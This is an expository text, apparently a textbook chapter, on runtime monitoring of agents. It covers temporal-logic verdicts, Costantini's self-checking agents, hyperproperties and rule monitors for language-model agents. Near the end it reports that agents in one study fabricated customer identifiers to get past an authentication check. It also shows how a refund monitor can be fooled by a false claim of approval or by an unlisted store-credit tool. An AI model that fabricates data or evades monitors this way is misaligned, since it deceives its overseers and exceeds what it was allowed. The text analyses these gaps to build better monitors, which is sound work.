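The proofs so far needed a model of the agent, its environment or both. For an agent that keeps learning, there may be no reliable model. *Ensuring Agent Properties under Arbitrary Sequences of Incoming Events* (Costantini, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2010) points out that model checking an agent program involves rewriting it in the checker's language, and nobody can repeat this every time the agent learns a fact or a rule. Testing the agent in advance isn't enough either, because tests cannot cover every situation and nobody knows what the agent will have learned by the time it meets one. But a monitor can still check the trace as the agent runs, whatever program produced it.

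### Three verdicts

After each step, the monitor has a formula φ and the finite beginning of a trace. Its verdict is

- *satisfied* if φ is true on every continuation;
- *violated* if φ is false on every continuation;
- *undecided* if φ is true on some continuations and false on others.

As in the definitions of safety and liveness, a continuation can be any sequence of states.

The monitor can find the verdict by running two Büchi automata side by side, one for φ and one for ¬φ. For each automaton, it tracks the possible current states and drops those from which the automaton cannot accept any continuation. The formula is violated if no states are left for φ, and satisfied if none are left for ¬φ.

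In this run of the invented crossing, the lamp is faulty and a train comes two steps after a green light. The last three columns show the verdict after each step.

| Step | Cart | Lamp | Train | G ¬(on ∧ train) | F across | G (waiting → F across) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | waiting | red | no | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| 1 | waiting | green | no | undecided | undecided | undecided |
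| 2 | first | red | no | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| 3 | second | red | yes | violated | undecided | undecided |
| 4 | across | red | no | violated | satisfied | undecided |

A monitor for the lamp's guarantee, G (green → X ¬train ∧ X X ¬train), would also report a violation at step 3, which is too late to protect this cart. If the monitor had been running before the cart arrived, it might have detected a train following a green light while the crossing was empty.

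In *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018) make this kind of check part of verification. In their example, the designer of a cruise control assumes that no driver brakes and accelerates at the same time, which leaves the model checker fewer cases to search. If the program crashes when a driver does press both pedals, the proof succeeds even though the real car can fail. Ferrando and colleagues therefore write the assumptions once, in a notation from which they generate both the checker's model of the environment and a monitor. If the monitor reports a violation during testing, the developer corrects the assumptions and repeats the proof. If it reports one after deployment, the car should hand control to a person or a failsafe system.

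### Why a response needs a deadline

A monitor can never decide G (request → F response), just as it can never decide the arrival requirement, G (waiting → F across), which has the same form. After any finite beginning of a trace, the formula would be true if every later step had a response, and false if a new request never got one. A formula is *monitorable* if, after any finite beginning, some finite continuation would settle the verdict, so this formula isn't monitorable. G ¬(on ∧ train) is monitorable because a collision would settle it, even though a monitor for a safe cart always outputs "undecided".

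With a deadline, a monitor can detect a violation from a finite trace. Under G (request → F≤5 response), it can report a violation if no response has come by the fifth step after a request. It still cannot report "satisfied", because a later request may go unanswered. That verdict requires a bound on G as well. If the requirement covers only requests made at steps 0 to 100, the monitor has a final verdict by step 105.

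In *Self-checking Logical Agents*, Costantini (2012) calls the step at which a time-limited formula is sure to be settled the formula's "crucial state". This is the last step of the interval the formula covers. A formula whose interval never ends, such as "never after step m", has no crucial state.

### Agents that check themselves

Costantini's agents have built-in monitors. Each agent's program consists of rules, and a learning step or a decision can add or remove a rule, with effect from the next state. The requirements are in a separate layer and concern the agent's history, a time-stamped record of what it has perceived, concluded and done, so they keep their meaning when the rules change.

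This layer uses A-ILTL (agent-oriented interval LTL). Its operators have explicit start and end times, as in EVENTUALLY(m, n; k) φ, which requires φ to hold at some point between times m and n; k sets how often the agent tests the formula. Costantini does not allow nested interval operators, which keeps the logic no harder to decide than LTL. Until the crucial state, the agent treats an undecided formula as if it held.

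A formula can have a repair action for when it fails and an improvement action for when it succeeds. In one of Costantini's examples, a person wants to lose five kilograms by 10 June. The person starts a stricter diet if this fails and resumes normal eating if it succeeds.

The longest example is an agent that runs a cash machine in a small room. When a customer comes in at time T, the agent expects the customer to leave by T + 5 minutes. It tests this every 30 seconds and alerts a human operator if the customer is still there. Another constraint concerns the supply of money:

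| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Starts when | the agent has filled the machine, at time T |
| Constraint | the machine holds more than a minimum amount from T to T + 8 hours |
| Events that don't suspend it | withdrawals, however many |
| Event that cancels it | a robbery |
| If violated | refill the machine and reconsider the standard amount |
| If cancelled | call the police |

The violation is evidence that the standard amount was too small, so the agent can learn from the monitor's verdict and revise the amount. Costantini built a prototype in DALI, a logic programming language for agents, but did not measure how often such repairs succeed. The framework starts a repair without establishing that it will restore the property.

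### What happens between two tests

Testing with interval k means applying the operator only to every k-th state. This weakens "always", which no longer covers the states in between, and strengthens "eventually", which now requires φ to hold at one of the tested states.

Both changes can cause errors at the crossing. Suppose a monitor tests for collisions at steps 0, 3, 6 and so on. A cart that enters on a green light at step 3 is on the rails at steps 4 and 5 and across at step 6. The monitor never tests while the cart is on the rails, so it reports no violation even if a train hits the cart at step 5. Conversely, if the light must be green at some point in steps 0 to 9 and is green only at step 4, the monitor reports a violation that did not happen.

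Recording events removes some of these errors. The cash machine searches its history for the customer's exit, so it still detects an exit that happened between two tests. A customer who stays is noticed at most 30 seconds late. But the history contains only the events the agent perceived, in the order it perceived them, which may differ from the order in which they occurred.

A shortage of money can also go unnoticed until the next test. Costantini handles this with the ordinary rules. The rule for paying out has its own guard, which compares the requested sum with what is left and prints an error message if there isn't enough. The agent evaluates this guard at every withdrawal, so it doesn't have to wait for the next test to detect a shortage. Periodic checks therefore suit problems that the agent can repair afterwards. A requirement like "no collision" should be enforced by a guard or a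 shield, which acts before the violation.

### Requirements that compare histories

Some requirements on learning concern what the agent would have done with different experience. One example is "better experiences lead to at least as much trust". Suppose that the cart learns how far to trust the lamp, on a scale that starts at 5. A green light that proves true is a good experience and adds 1. A false one is a bad experience and subtracts 2 for every good experience immediately before it, as if the cart were disappointed. Here are two possible histories:

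| Experience | Trace 1 | Trust | Trace 2 | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | good | 6 | good | 6 |
| second | good | 7 | bad | 4 |
| third | bad | 3 | bad | 4 |

The experiences in trace 1 are at least as good at every point, but trust ends up lower, so the cart violates the requirement.

No LTL formula can express this requirement. Suppose a formula φ did, so that an agent meets the requirement exactly when all its traces satisfy φ. An agent that can produce only trace 1 meets the requirement, because there is no other trace to compare it with, so trace 1 satisfies φ. By the same argument, trace 2 satisfies φ. An agent that can produce both traces would then satisfy φ, although it violates the requirement.

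The Temporal Trace Language (TTL) of Catholijn Jonker, Jan Treur and colleagues avoids the problem by treating traces and times as objects that a formula can quantify over. With *exp* for the quality of an experience, and γ₁ and γ₂ for traces, the requirement is

∀γ₁, γ₂, t: [∀t′ ≤ t: exp(γ₁, t′) ≥ exp(γ₂, t′)] → trust(γ₁, t) ≥ trust(γ₂, t)

For the two traces above, the bracket is true at t = 3, but the right-hand side would require 3 ≥ 4.

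Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider introduced the term "hyperproperties" in 2008 for requirements on sets of traces. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) lists information flow, knowledge and robustness as further examples. Requirements that use the knowledge operator K are hyperproperties because what the cart knows depends on the other traces that fit its observations.

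HyperLTL extends LTL to such requirements. As the grammar in HyperQB's *HyperLTL* shows, a formula first names some traces with "for all" or "there is", and then uses temporal operators on propositions labelled with those names. For the cart, the formula is

∀π ∀π′: T W (good_π′ ∧ ¬good_π)

where T is short for "trust on π is at least as high as on π′". With finitely many trust levels, one can write T out in plain propositions. The formula requires T to hold until the first time that π′ has a good experience and π a bad one, or forever if that never happens. TTL can also do arithmetic on the values directly.

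Suppose a designer checks every pair in a finite set of recorded traces. If any pair violates the formula, the agent violates the requirement. If none does, this may only be because few pairs test the formula. A set of 100 traces has 9,900 ordered pairs. If each experience is independently good or bad with equal probability, the first trace is at least as good as the second at every one of the first ten experiences in about 5.6% of pairs, or roughly 560. For the first fifty experiences, the expected number of such pairs is 0.006, so almost all the testing concerns the early part of the traces.

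If the designer can choose the experiences, as in a simulator, it is better to run the agent on pairs of histories that differ in a single experience. Suppose trust depends only on the experiences so far. One can turn any history into a better one by changing bad experiences to good ones one at a time, so if no single change lowers trust, the changes together don't either. For ten experiences there are 10 × 2⁹ = 5,120 such pairs. Checking them all proves the requirement for the first ten experiences, but not for the eleventh.

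Even a failed check is inconclusive for a formula that says "there is a trace". If every trace must have a partner with some property, the missing partner may be a trace that nobody has recorded.

### Temporal rules for agents built on language models

An agent built on a large language model produces text, including calls to tools such as a database or a payment system. Its rules are not in any program that a designer could translate, but its tool calls form a trace. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveys 38 studies on specifying and enforcing requirements for such agents. Thirteen use temporal logic, more than use any other formal method.

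A typical rule is that a support agent may not pay a refund before a manager has approved it, written ¬refund W approved. Under this formula, one approval covers all later refunds. If each refund needs its own approval, the designer must add G (refund → X (¬refund W approved)). A monitor between the model and its tools works out which propositions the next call would make true, and blocks the call if it would violate the formula.

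Tasks usually end, so this work evaluates formulas over finite traces. A request that still has no response when the task ends is then a violation, even if the formula sets no deadline. But the monitor can detect this only at the end, and blocking the agent's calls cannot produce the missing response.

The monitor can also intervene before the model has finished writing a call. The Agent-C system translates the temporal rules into constraints for a solver, which steers the model away from rule-breaking calls as it generates text. Dantas and colleagues report that this raised conformance from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5 and from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, both 2025 models. GPT-5 also completed more tasks, 70.6% instead of 66.1%, because Agent-C replaces a forbidden call with a permitted one instead of only blocking it.

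ProbGuard, another system in the survey, replaces "undecided" with an estimate of the probability that the current run will end in a violation. It bases this estimate on how likely the agent is to move from one kind of state to another, which it learns from earlier traces. In driving tests, it gave warnings up to 15.84 seconds ahead without false alarms. In household tasks, it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% while the agent still completed 80% of its tasks. The estimates may be wrong if the agent has changed since the traces were recorded.

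Blocking forbidden actions does not ensure that an agent completes its task. In a study of agents that handle customer transactions, a monitor stopped up to 94% of forbidden actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. They made up customer identifiers to get past the authentication check, and when the monitor blocked one, they tried another. The study used two fairly small open-weight models, and Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of its figures as very low because nobody has replicated them. Agent-C completed a higher share of tasks, so the outcome may depend on whether the system offers the agent a permitted alternative.

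All these figures measure conformance to a formula, which may not express what the designer meant. Language models can translate ordinary sentences into LTL, and over 90% of the results are well-formed, but fewer have the intended meaning. The survey's clearest numbers are for a different notation, the planning language PDDL, in which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, produced well-formed descriptions 96.1% of the time and correct ones 24.8% of the time. The best specially trained model was correct 34.2% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a checker still cannot detect a wrong translation.

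Even if the formula is right, something has to decide when *refund* and *approved* are true. Suppose that the invented support agent's monitor sets *approved* when a message mentions a manager's consent, and *refund* when the agent calls the refund tool:

| Step | Event | Monitor sets | What is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the customer writes that the manager has already agreed | approved | nobody has approved anything |
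| 2 | the agent uses the store-credit tool to pay back 80 dollars | nothing | the customer has received a refund |

The monitor reports no violation, and either mistake alone would have caused this. The link between *approved* and a real approval is a sensor assumption, like G (bel green → green) for the cart. It is easier to justify if *approved* comes from the approval system's records than if it comes from words in a conversation. For *refund*, the designer needs a complete list of the calls that can return money, and has to update it whenever the agent gets a new tool.

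The made-up customer identifiers got through because of the same weakness. A rule about the order of calls constrains what the agent does and when, but not whether the identifier in a call is genuine. Dantas and colleagues compare seven systems on this point and find that six do not address it and Agent-C does only partly. They propose a monitor, which none of the 38 studies had built, that looks up every identifier in a trusted index before the call goes through.
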